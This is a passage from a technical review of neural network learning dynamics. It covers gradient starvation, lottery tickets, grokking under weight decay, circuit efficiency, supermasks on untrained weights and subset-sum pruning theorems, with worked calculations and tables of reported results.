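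*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect. It analysed a simplified case in which every example contains one feature but only some contain a second. The common feature slowed the learning of the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points in two classes on a plane. A network with 500 hidden neurons learned to use both coordinates when no straight line could separate the classes. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line sufficient, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, although a curved boundary using both coordinates arguably matched the arrangement of the points better. This didn't change with longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

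Gissin and colleagues describe a related process in their linear model. Coefficients grow one after another until the active ones can separate the training examples. After that, mostly the active coefficients keep growing, which reduces the loss and weakens the training signal to the rest. The networks in their experiments reached sparse solutions, which is consistent with this explanation.

Gradient starvation can help a small subnetwork take over, but that subnetwork may be near-optimal only on the training examples. A second feature that makes no difference on those examples could matter on new ones. So to assess a claim that a near-optimal subnetwork dominates, we need to know which data the loss is measured on.

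### A model in which only some units learn

The evidence so far concerns networks that predict an answer from an input. Thériault, Tosello and Tantari (2024), in *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting*, found a similar division between winners and losers in restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to generate data. These networks have visible units, which hold an example, and hidden units, which represent regularities in the data. The weights connecting one hidden unit to all the visible units form a pattern.

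A teacher machine generates examples from its own patterns, and a student machine is trained to recover those patterns from the examples. Thériault and colleagues measured success by multiplying each weight in a student pattern by the corresponding weight in a teacher pattern and averaging the products. With weights of +1 and −1, this overlap is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.

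If the student has more hidden units than the teacher, the extra units could help by sharing patterns. Thériault and colleagues compared two kinds of solution, assuming uncorrelated teacher patterns. In the one-to-one solution, one student unit learns each teacher pattern, and the remaining units end up with patterns unrelated to the teacher's. In the shared solution, two student units learn the same teacher pattern, each less accurately.

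The calculations use methods from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the behaviour of large collections of particles. They suggest that a very large student always favours the one-to-one solution. In simulations with weights of +1 and −1 and little noise, the student reached that solution even from random starting weights. The calculations are approximate when the student and teacher have different numbers of hidden units, but they agreed well with simulations of this case.

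Here, some of the student's units clearly recover the teacher while the others contribute nothing. In the version with weights of +1 and −1, every unit has the same norm, so comparing norms would not reveal this split. The number of winning units depends on the teacher. If the teacher has four hidden units and the student has eight, half of the student's units win, so the winning subnetwork isn't especially sparse.

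Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/25), reports a lottery-ticket test of this model, using weights that could take any value. The teacher had four hidden units. The test ran as follows:

1. Train a student with eight hidden units and save its starting weights.
2. Keep the four units whose patterns have the largest norms after training, and return them to their starting weights.
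3. Train these four units alone.
4. Train a control student with four new randomly initialised units, and compare how quickly the two students recover the teacher's patterns.

The selected units learned faster at first, but both students ended up equally good. The selected units overlapped only slightly with the teacher's patterns at the start, so they were not already close to the answer. Thériault suggests that the shape of the loss around their starting weights may have mattered more. Similarly, the winning neurons in Edelman and colleagues' result started with poor accuracy but learned quickly.

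Unlike in the parity experiments, extra width did not reduce the amount of data needed in this model. The smallest ratio of examples to visible units at which the student could begin to learn was the same for any number of student units. Extra neurons help when the main difficulty is finding a rare, well-placed start, but this result limits how far we can generalise about width.

Correlations between the teacher's patterns changed the result. When the student and teacher had equal numbers of hidden units, learning happened in stages as the amount of data increased:

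- Just above the threshold, all the student units learned the same pattern, made up of what the teacher's patterns had in common.
- With more data, the student units became different from one another, but each still resembled all the teacher's patterns equally.
- With still more data, each student unit learned a different teacher pattern.

Units can duplicate one another because the data don't yet distinguish their roles. In the ticket test, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between the teacher's patterns reduced the selected units' lead. Thériault interprets this as a sign that correlated data make the student less sensitive to its starting weights.

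### Learning rate and noise

The growth law assumes infinitely small training steps. Gissin and colleagues extended their two-layer result to ordinary gradient descent for learning rates up to about 0.83 divided by the largest target. Within that limit, the starting weights must still be extremely small when two targets are close.

Real training also has noise, because each step uses only a small batch of examples. The growth law depends on a neuron's current norm, so an early random disturbance can act like a difference in starting weights. With κ = 3, noise that made one of two equal neurons 10% larger at norm 0.001 could turn into a hundredfold lead, whereas with κ = 2 the lead would stay at 10%. This is one way the order of the data could determine the outcome, as in the earlier experiments where identical starting weights led to different low-error regions.

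A low learning rate can preserve more of a subnetwork's original advantage, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a ticket's starting weights matter more at low rates. Their experiments concern which individual weights to prune, so they don't show whether a high rate spreads the work across more of the full network.

The restricted Boltzmann machine gives more direct evidence about sharing. The student's temperature controls how much randomness remains in its weights. In simulations by Thériault and colleagues near the temperature at which learning breaks down, the student repeatedly jumped between the one-to-one and shared solutions, which they attribute to the limited size of the simulated networks. Their calculations also predict that a student with a temperature too far below the teacher's could settle on patterns unrelated to any of the teacher's, even with enough data to learn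 at a higher temperature. A moderate amount of noise can therefore help units that match the teacher's patterns become dominant.

Students with two hidden units, trained by a teacher with one, sometimes stayed near the shared solution when the learning rate fell too quickly. But the students that got stuck also started with both units leaning towards the same teacher pattern, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the starting weights. The training method also deliberately adds noise to the updates, so the result may not carry over to ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

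### The conditions compared

| Condition | Effect on dominance | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights | Widen the gap between the leader and its rivals | Proofs for simple linear models, including Gissin and colleagues' |
| Three or more weights in a row | Turn small early advantages into large ones | Proof by Gissin and colleagues and an illustration from the growth law |
| Large starting weights | Favour many small changes over a few large ones | Analysis of linear networks and experiments by Woodworth and colleagues |
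| More neurons | Make a well-placed neuron more likely, but also make several more likely | Proofs and about 200,000 runs on sparse parity by Edelman and colleagues |
| Redundant features | Stop growing once another feature has removed the error | Simplified theory and a small experiment in *Gradient Starvation* |
| Complementary features | Keep growing under squared error, but may lose their signal in classification | Proofs for diagonal linear networks and small classification experiments |
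| Uncorrelated patterns with enough data | Favour one winning unit for each pattern | Approximate calculations and simulations by Thériault and colleagues |
| Correlated patterns with limited data | Make several units learn the same features | Approximate calculations and simulations by Thériault |
| A learning rate that falls too quickly | May leave two units sharing a pattern | Simulations in which the starting weights also differed |

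## Can a sparse subnetwork overtake one that already fits the data?

Under the growth law, neurons that are outgrown by others stay at the size they had reached. With weight decay, they shrink unless they help reduce the error, so a small group of neurons may replace a larger group that had already fitted every training example. The best evidence for this comes from grokking, in which a network's test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data.

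### Six to eight neurons out of a thousand

Merrill and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on the lamp puzzle, with three working switches out of 40. They coded each switch as +1 or −1, so the right answer is the product of the three working ones. They trained the network on 1,000 examples with a weight decay of 0.01 and tested it on 100 others. They repeated this five times with different starting weights and training examples.

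The network soon classified all the training examples correctly, but its test accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. At this stage, its predictions depended on a large part of the hidden layer. Much later, test accuracy jumped to 100%. At the same moment, the active subnetwork needed to reproduce the network's predictions shrank by orders of magnitude, to six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two.

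Merrill and colleagues then traced these neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, they had about the same average norm as the remaining neurons and a random control group. Their average norm then rose rapidly, while the norms of the other neurons slowly shrank. The neurons that had been largest when the network first fitted the training data grew slightly more and then decayed.

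So when the network first fitted its data, magnitude pruning would have kept neurons other than the eventual winners. But a neuron's norm doesn't show which inputs it responds to, so the winners may already have had some other advantage.

After the jump, the small subnetwork gave the same test predictions as the full network, and the other neurons on their own did worse than they had before the jump. The subnetwork therefore passes both the agreement and removal tests for dominance, at least for predicted labels. Merrill and colleagues think the growth in norm probably caused the subnetwork to become dominant, but their evidence is only that the two happened together. They saw the same pattern with a tenth of the weight decay and with four working switches instead of three.

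*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) tested training rules modelled on biology and reported a similar number of active neurons. In the best runs on sparse parity, about seven neurons remained active and about 71% of the hidden layer was dead. Because these rules push the network towards a compact solution, this is weaker evidence that ordinary training produces one.

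The dense network that fits the data first may do more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues also trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic. Before its test accuracy jumped, it was near zero on division but above chance on addition. The accuracy on addition matched the share of test sums that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example, such as using 3 + 5 to answer 5 + 3.

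### Why so few neurons are enough

The lamp depends on only three switches, which have eight possible settings. A single hidden neuron can detect any one of these settings. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) equals 1 when all three inputs are +1 and zero otherwise. A network can use eight such neurons, with positive outgoing weights for the four settings whose product is +1 and negative weights for the other four. The weights from the remaining 37 switches can be zero.

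Merrill and colleagues also found a solution with six neurons. Four detect the positive settings. The other two are broader, each responding to two negative settings and one positive setting. On that positive setting, the matching detector has a much larger outgoing weight, so its output outweighs the broad neuron's.

The sizes of the winning subnetworks match these two designs, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned variants of them. The match is only weak evidence, since other arrangements could also use six or eight neurons. The dominant subnetworks were sparse but not as sparse as possible, because a design that works from the sum of the three inputs needs only four neurons, and none of the five runs ended with a subnetwork that small.

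### How weight decay can replace one group with another

Suppose two groups of neurons, A and B, are interchangeable on the training data, so either can give the right answers. Each group's output is proportional to its squared norm, as in a two-layer ReLU network whose neurons keep their directions. A produces 1 unit of output per unit of squared norm, and B produces 0.9.

If fitting the data takes 1 unit of output, A alone needs a squared norm of 1, and B alone needs 1.11. If each supplies half the output, the total is 1.06. Moving any output from B to A lowers the total, so the solution with the smallest norm uses only A. This would still be true if B were only 1% less efficient.

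To see how quickly A takes over, let n be a group's norm, e its efficiency and λ the rate of weight decay. Let g be the pull from the remaining training error, which is the same for both groups because they are interchangeable. Each group's norm then changes at the relative rate

(1/n) · dn/dt = g·e − λ.

While B produces nearly all of the output, its norm settles where the pull and the decay balance, so 0.9g = λ. At that value of g, the pull on A exceeds the decay, so A grows at a relative rate of about 0.11λ. Once A produces nearly all of the output, g falls to λ and B shrinks at a relative rate of 0.1λ.

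With λ = 0.01 per unit of time, B's norm shrinks by 0.001 of its value per unit of time, so it takes ln(100)/0.001, or about 4,600 units, to fall a hundredfold. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Merrill and colleagues used, this would be about 46,000 training steps. This is only an illustration, because the efficiency gap in their networks is unknown.

The same equation shows why a takeover can look sudden. If A starts with a hundredth of B's norm, it supplies less than 10% of the output for about the first 3,100 units of time. Its share then rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,100 units. A grows at a nearly constant percentage rate for much of this time, but the early growth has almost no effect on the output.

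The calculation also predicts that halving the weight decay doubles the time a takeover needs. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a more general result about this timing. With weak weight decay λ, training first proceeds almost as it would without decay, until it reaches a set of weights where the training loss has zero gradient. After a time of order 1/λ, the weights start to drift along this set in the direction that reduces their norm. The theorem is only about optimisation, so it doesn't guarantee better test accuracy. It also excludes classification tasks in which the weights would grow indefinitely without decay.

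*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) provides a rough check. It trained networks on addition and multiplication at once, with three runs for each strength of weight decay. The table shows when test accuracy on addition first reached 90%.

| Weight decay | Average steps to reach 90% | Weight decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
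| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | Never | – |

If the delay were exactly proportional to 1/λ, the last column would be constant. It stays within about 20% for λ from 0.1 to 0.5 but not at λ = 1.0, where the decay may be too strong for the theory to apply.

Very strong weight decay can also prevent learning, because it shrinks useful neurons faster than the training data can make them grow. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with about 12,000 weights was trained to add numbers modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with a decay of 0.1 and none with a decay of 1.0.

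### Efficient circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that grokking is a change from an inefficient way of fitting the data to a more efficient one. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores for the possible answers with a smaller norm.

In their explanation, grokking occurs when three conditions hold:

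- one circuit memorises the training examples, while another also works on new examples;
- the generalising circuit is more efficient;
- the generalising circuit develops more slowly.

They built a simple simulation with both circuits and removed the last two conditions one at a time. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, test performance never improved. When both circuits learned equally fast, test performance improved from the start.

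Varma and colleagues also proved that the best solution sometimes uses more than one circuit. Suppose a circuit's output is proportional to its norm raised to the power κ, as in the growth law. If κ is 2 or more, the best solution uses only the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, all the circuits contribute to the output, and the more efficient ones contribute more. In their simulation, κ was 1.2 and the memorising circuit needed twice the norm of the generalising one to produce the same output. By their formula, the generalising circuit should supply eight times as much output as the memorising one.

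The theorem describes the optimal solution but doesn't show that training will reach it. With κ = 3, the relative growth rate from the earlier calculation depends on a group's current norm. If B already fits the data, A can grow only if its norm is more than 90% of B's. With a smaller norm, A would shrink to zero, even though it is more efficient. Extra depth can therefore prevent a more efficient circuit from replacing the one that fit the data first. Deeper networks do grok, so something else, such as neurons changing direction, must help the better circuit grow in those networks.

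### Reversing the takeover

The theory also predicts that the amount of training data determines which circuit dominates. A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. At some critical dataset size, the two should be equally efficient.

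Varma and colleagues tested this by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. To measure generalisation alone, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the scores came from the wave-based method these networks use to add. As predicted, memorising networks needed larger norms when they had more examples, while generalising ones did not. But efficiency varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

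They then took networks that had learned addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy fell sharply, to near zero for the smallest sets, although the networks still classified their remaining training examples correctly. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. As the theory predicts, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. They found the same result on most of the other tasks they tried.

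A dominant circuit can therefore lose its position without any new examples. The networks forgot the general method even though it still fitted all the remaining data. This is hard to explain if a circuit dominates because of a lucky start, but it makes sense if dominance depends on the balance between fitting the data and keeping the weights small.

Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets near the critical size, with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, to look for networks that would settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy long after they had fitted the training data, including one that reached 83%. Others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. The critical size also depended on a network's earlier training. Ungrokked networks reached about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 examples,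 while a network trained from random weights needed about 2,000.

These experiments don't identify a set of neurons that takes over. Varma and colleagues separated the circuits by the pattern of their outputs and treated everything that didn't fit the wave-based pattern as memorisation. They warn that this probably overstates the strength of the generalising circuit. In the parity network, one sparse mask replaced another, but the theory's success doesn't imply that the same happens here, because the two circuits could use many of the same weights.

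### Tickets from a network that has generalised

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, looked for such masks directly. They trained a network with 48 hidden neurons on modular addition until it generalised, pruned the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest. They call the result a grokked ticket. When they trained it alone, its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy, so most of the delay disappeared. Grokked tickets also shortened the delay on sparse parity, on MNIST digits and in a small transformer.

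The full network generalised after about 25,000 epochs. Masks taken before then gave tickets that didn't fully generalise, while later masks gave tickets that generalised perfectly and quickly. The set of largest weights changed fastest between about 16,000 and 20,000 epochs, when test accuracy was also changing most.

A ticket has fewer weights than the full network, so it starts with a smaller norm, which might explain why it generalises faster. To check this, Minegishi and colleagues scaled down a full network's starting weights to match the ticket's norm. The scaled-down network still generalised much more slowly than the ticket. They also pruned untrained networks to the same sparsity with three established methods and at random. The established methods gave worse results than the full network, and in some cases worse than random pruning.

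They conclude that the ticket's structure matters more than its norm or sparsity. The experiments support this for tickets trained in isolation. But the mask carries information from later in training, as Zhou and colleagues found for ordinary winning tickets. Matching the overall sparsity also still allows the sparsity of individual layers to differ, and such differences accounted for much of the benefit in two of Kuhn and colleagues' networks.

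Grokked tickets keep 40% of the weights, so they are also much less sparse than the subnetworks in the parity experiment, which have six to eight neurons out of 1,000.

In another experiment, which tests more directly what the full network contains, Minegishi and colleagues started from weights that fitted the training data but did not yet generalise well. They froze these weights and trained only a score for each connection, keeping the connections with the highest scores. After 2,000 epochs, test accuracy averaged 92%. So the frozen weights already contained a subnetwork that nearly solved the task, though it did not yet determine the full network's output.

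Ordinary training with weight decay did better from the same starting point, reaching 100% accuracy after 1,400 epochs. Combining weight decay with the search over connections gave the highest accuracy early on. Weight decay was unnecessary once the mask was good enough. A ticket with 81% of its weights removed generalised fully without weight decay, though tickets failed when 90% were removed. Minegishi and colleagues take this to mean that weight decay mainly helps find the right structure.

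### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues describe as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors explain many cases in which grokking fails without weight decay. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. After a network has fitted its data, it can lower the loss further by scaling up all its scores, without changing any prediction. Eventually the score for the right answer is so far ahead that the other exponentials are lost to rounding when the computer adds them up. With 32-bit numbers, this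 takes a lead of roughly 16. The calculated loss is then exactly zero, and the training signal for the right answer disappears.

Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a version that grows more slowly. Networks with two hidden layers then grokked modular addition and sparse parity without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. In another test, the team removed the part of each training step that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised without the usual delay.

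Grokking therefore does not require a falling norm, although a falling norm is common with weight decay. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm fell in all 14 runs that had a delay. When those networks generalised, their norm was typically 42% of what it had been when they first fitted the data. Networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner.

The parity experiment by Merrill and colleagues used a loss that doesn't involve softmax and is exactly zero for any example that the network gets right by a set margin. Without weight decay, training would stop as soon as every example passed that margin, before a second group of neurons could take over. So weight decay may have been essential in their experiment even though it isn't essential for grokking in general.

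The kind of penalty also affects which solution training reaches. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, studied penalties other than the squared norm, including one on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours sparse solutions. They proved that if the penalty favours a solution that generalises, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty's strength. In a linear model with one weight per input, the absolute-value penalty recovered a sparse solution after a delay, while ordinary weight decay did not.

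This can be reconciled with the parity result because weight decay on two consecutive weights acts like an absolute-value penalty on their product. If the product ab must equal c, the minimum of a² + b² is 2|c|. Ordinary weight decay can therefore favour a few active neurons in a two-layer network, even though it spreads weight across many inputs in a single-layer model. Notsawo and colleagues likewise found that deeper linear networks could recover sparse solutions without any explicit penalty.

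*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalised when trained without weight decay but later lost their test accuracy. In an otherwise identical experiment with a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy remained stable.

### How far the small tasks carry

Parity is an unusually favourable case for a sparse subnetwork, because a handful of neurons can compute the answer exactly and partial solutions are of little use. Modular addition is less clear-cut, because the general method may involve much of the network. Minegishi and colleagues similarly contrast their tasks with parity, where sparsity is evident.

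Grokking also depends on how the inputs are encoded. In most experiments on modular addition, each number has its own input, so a network can easily memorise individual sums. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, training and test accuracy rose together without weight decay, so there was no memorising stage for a better solution to replace.

Some evidence comes from outside arithmetic and logic puzzles. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) trained a network to classify states of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists use to study changes of phase. Many neurons became inactive during grokking, and many weights approached zero. With standard starting weights and no weight decay, the network neither became sparser nor grokked. The increase in sparsity during grokking resembles the change from a dense to a sparse network in the parity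 experiment, but it doesn't show that the remaining neurons had previously been outcompeted.

Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in realistic networks too. But such networks need many circuits for different skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, so one efficient circuit can't replace all the others. Their explanation of the sudden jump also assumes that the network has only a quickly learned, inefficient group of circuits and a slowly learned, efficient one. If a network has many circuits in between, better ones may replace worse ones gradually, without a moment when a single subnetwork takes over.

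## Is the winner there from the start, or does training build it?

Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had fitted its training data but did not yet generalise well, froze its weights, and found a subnetwork with a test accuracy of 92%. Even untrained weights contain subnetworks that partly solve a task. But a good subnetwork can exist among random weights without gradient descent ever strengthening it, so these findings don't show that training only brings out a winner that was there from the start.

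### Masks that work on untrained weights

Zhou and colleagues found that many winning tickets did much better than chance with their weights reset to their starting values, before any retraining. They call a mask with this effect a supermask. One good method was to train the full network and keep the weights that ended up large without changing sign. Applied to the untrained weights, such masks reached up to 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Training the mask itself while keeping the weights fixed raised accuracy to 95.3% and 65.4%. For comparison, a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels, gets about 88% of MNIST digits right.

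The first kind of supermask comes from a trained network, so it carries some of what that network learned. A simple calculation shows how much the signs alone can carry. Suppose training completely overwrote a neuron's weights, leaving final values unrelated to the starting ones. If we return to the starting values and delete every weight whose sign changed, about half of the weights survive. The correlation between the masked starting weights and the final weights is about 0.45, compared with zero before masking. The mask alone therefore moves the neuron a good part of the way to its trained state. Zhou and colleagues also describe masking as behaving like training.

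Other methods look for the mask without training the weights. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) recounts the best-known result, in which Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found a subnetwork of a randomly initialised Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score, adjusts the scores during training and keeps the highest-scoring weights.

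Tsayag and Lindenbaum replaced the scores with gates. Each frozen weight is multiplied by

z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε)),

where μ is a number that training adjusts and ε is random noise, drawn afresh during training. The noise makes the average number of open gates a smooth function of the μ values, so gradient descent can reduce it along with the loss. It also lets a closed gate reopen. After training, the noise is switched off and the weights with positive μ stay.

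| Network and dataset | Weights deleted | Accuracy with untrained weights | Accuracy of a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 45% | 96% | 96.95% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 83.1% | Not given |
| Wide ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 88% | Not given |
| Swin-T (a vision transformer), CIFAR-10 | 50% | 80% | 87.26% |

On MNIST, the subnetwork's accuracy is within a percentage point of the trained network's, but it keeps more than half the weights. The ResNet-50 subnetwork is much sparser. However, a trained ResNet-50 reached 93.48% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the subnetwork is probably about ten points less accurate, allowing for differences in set-up. None of these subnetworks is both very sparse and clearly near-optimal.

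Deleting about half of the weights gives the search the most masks to choose from. With 100 weights, there are about 10²⁹ masks that keep 50, but only about 2 × 10¹³ that keep ten. Tsayag and Lindenbaum note that their MNIST result fits earlier findings that roughly 50% is a good sparsity level for untrained subnetworks.

The search works better still if it has more than two options for each weight. *Multicoated Supermasks Enhance Hidden Networks* overlays several nested masks, so that each weight can in effect be kept at different strengths. With seven masks, a random ResNet-101 matched an ordinary trained ResNet-50 and took up about a tenth of the space. A computer can regenerate the random weights from a short seed, so it only has to store the masks, which contain everything the network has learned about images.

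### Twenty numbers and a million sums

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough random network contains a good approximation of any smaller network. The proofs that need the fewest random weights use subset sums. If we have 20 random numbers between −1 and 1 and can include or leave out each one, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sums. Most of them lie between about −4 and 4, less than 0.00001 apart on average. For any target between −1 and 1, some subset usually has a sum within about 0.00001 of it. If we could only use one number at a time, we would need about 100,000 random numbers to expect one that close.

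To approximate one weight w of a smaller network, the random network needs a couple of dozen routes between the two points that w connects. Each route multiplies two random weights in consecutive layers, so the random network has to be twice as deep as the smaller one. The mask keeps a subset of routes whose products add up to roughly w. Positive and negative inputs need separate routes, because a ReLU neuron passes on only one sign.

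Each extra route doubles the number of sums and roughly halves the error, so about ten more routes per weight make the imitation a thousand times more precise. A bigger target has more weights whose errors can add up, so each weight must be imitated more precisely, but the number of routes needed per weight grows only with the logarithm of the target's size.

Malach and colleagues (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind. For a target of width d and depth l, their random network had to be wider than the target by a factor of order d⁴l². Pensia and colleagues, whose result Tsayag and Lindenbaum summarise, reduced the factor to order log(dl). Ignoring constants, for a target with five layers of 100 neurons, the first factor is 2.5 billion and the second is about 6.

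The theorems apply to any target, good or bad, so the same random network contains approximations of both a network that recognises dogs and one that calls every dog a cat. If two neurons were connected by parallel wires with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, we could get any whole number up to their total by cutting some of the wires. But we would supply that number by choosing which wires to cut, so it would be odd to say that the wires had contained it beforehand.

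### What gradient descent does with the same numbers

Suppose a network should output 0.5x, and five direct routes carry x to the output with weights 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.66 and 0.12. Of the 32 subsets of these weights, the one with the sum closest to 0.5 is 0.83 − 0.41 + 0.12 = 0.54, so a mask that keeps these three weights gives a fairly good strong ticket.

Gradient descent improves the full network but makes this subset less accurate. The five weights initially add up to 0.15, so the output is too small by 0.35x. The slope of the loss is the same for every weight, so training raises each of them by 0.07, which makes the full network exactly right. But the three weights of the strong ticket now add up to 0.75, so the ticket's error has risen from 0.04 to 0.25.

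If each route had two weights in a row, the larger routes would change faster, as in the growth law. Even then, the size of each update would depend on the error of the whole sum, not on the subset's own error.

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, makes a similar argument about image classifiers. If a random network had a neuron that responded reliably to dogs, gradient descent could strengthen that neuron's connection to the output. Wentworth finds this plausible for simple features such as edges, but not for dogs. A mask can isolate a subnetwork that detects dogs, but its neurons respond to dogs only once the mask has disconnected them from the rest of the network. In the full network, their activity doesn't correlate with dogs, so gradient descent wouldn't strengthen their connections to the output.

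One reply in the debate was that no single neuron has to respond to dogs. If some weighted combination of neurons did, gradient descent could easily find it by adjusting the output weights. This relaxes Wentworth's condition, but the useful signal must still be present in the unmasked network.

Whether a suitable neuron exists at the start depends heavily on how many inputs the feature uses. A neuron with random weights has the right signs on k chosen inputs with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Among 1,000 such neurons, about 62 have the right signs for a given group of four inputs. For a group of 20 inputs, the chance that even one neuron does is about 0.1%.

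### Tickets that start near their final form

Bebchuk and Shavit studied features of the smaller size. They looked at the signs of a neuron's responses to the four inputs of each clause (one group in their logical formulas), and called certain sign patterns "codes". A neuron that raises the output should respond positively to all four inputs. A neuron that lowers it should respond positively to one input and negatively to the other three.

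They trained a layer with 32 neurons and 512 weights, kept the half of each neuron's weights whose deletion seemed most harmful, and reset these either to their starting values or to their values after ten epochs. They then trained this smaller network, the ticket, alone. For every code in the trained network, they checked how the same neuron had responded to the same clause at the start of training. They counted a response as near if at most one of its four signs was wrong.

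| Network | Test accuracy | Final codes that started near |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all 256 weights | 0.707 | 60.9% |
| 32 neurons, all 512 weights | 0.771 | 59.4% |
| 32 neurons, 256 random weights | 0.736 | 54.6% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from starting weights | 0.767 | 69.3% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from epoch 10 | 0.769 | 78.9% |

The ticket from the starting weights was almost as accurate as the full layer and had a clear head start over the random mask. Nearly the same share of all neuron-clause combinations were near codes at the start, 37.1% in the ticket and 37.0% under the random mask, but the ticket had them in the places where codes later formed.

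For the lottery ticket conjecture, though, the full layer's 59.4% is perhaps the most important number, because it comes from the full network's own training. If the starting signs had nothing to do with where codes form, we would expect about 31%, since 5 of the 16 possible sign patterns differ from any given code by at most one sign. So gradient descent tended to build codes where the random starting weights already had most or all of the right signs.

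Training also built many codes from poor starts, as about two-fifths of the final codes began with at least two wrong signs. Many places that started near a code never developed one, especially on neurons with several competing clauses. A good start made a code more likely, but the outcome also depended on what else the neuron had to detect.

The mask accounts for part of the ticket's head start. Where the full layer eventually had codes, 59.4% of the starting responses were near before any pruning. Applying the ticket's mask raised this to 66.6%, while a random mask lowered it to 45.6%. Choosing the mask therefore moved the network towards its final form before retraining began. Bebchuk and Shavit say that a ticket is not a finished circuit already present in the initial weights.

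After retraining, the ticket from the starting weights recovered about 53% of the full layer's codes on the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random mask. It recovered more if codes that moved to a different neuron are also counted, so what survives is better described as a set of features than as a set of connections.

It is unclear how far this would extend to larger features. With four inputs, a random response is often within one sign of the right pattern. With 20 inputs, this would happen about once in 50,000 tries, so training would have to build far more of the pattern.

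### Training as a contest between fixed candidates

In the informal version of the conjecture, training is a kind of reweighting that reinforces one subnetwork and dampens the rest. Bayesian updating is an exact form of reweighting. We start with a list of candidate predictors and give each a prior weight. After every example, we multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the right answer, then rescale the weights to sum to one.

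A candidate's loss on an example, in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. If one candidate's loss is 0.01 nats lower than another's on each example, it assigns about 1% more probability to the right answer. Over 10,000 examples, this small advantage compounds to a factor of e^(0.01 × 10,000) = e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, so the better candidate dominates.

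A very low prior only delays the winner's dominance. A candidate with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ starts 693 nats (1,000 × ln 2) behind a rival with a prior weight close to one. If it gains 0.01 nats on the rival per example, it catches up after about 69,000 examples.

But candidates that are close enough in quality still share the weight. If two start with equal weights and differ by 1/10,000 of a nat per example, the better one has only e times the weight of the other after 10,000 examples, a split of 73% to 27%. The number of rivals also matters. Suppose the best candidate has 1,000 rivals, each worse by 0.0005 nats per example, and all start with equal weights. After 10,000 examples, the best candidate holds 13% of the weight, and the rivals together hold almost seven times as much. After 20,000 examples, the best candidate holds 96%.

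So even pure reweighting doesn't guarantee a single winner when there are many near-optimal candidates. Large networks probably have many, since even randomly chosen subnetworks of VGG-16 could match the full network at moderate sparsity.

### Why subnetworks don't compete like this

The Bayesian calculation needs a separate weight for each candidate, but the 64 subnetworks of the six-weight network share only six numbers, too few to store a weight for each. In the simplest case, a single layer without ReLU, each connection belongs to half of the subnetworks, so the average output of all the subnetworks is always half the full network's output. Training changes what the subnetworks compute, but each keeps the same share in that average.

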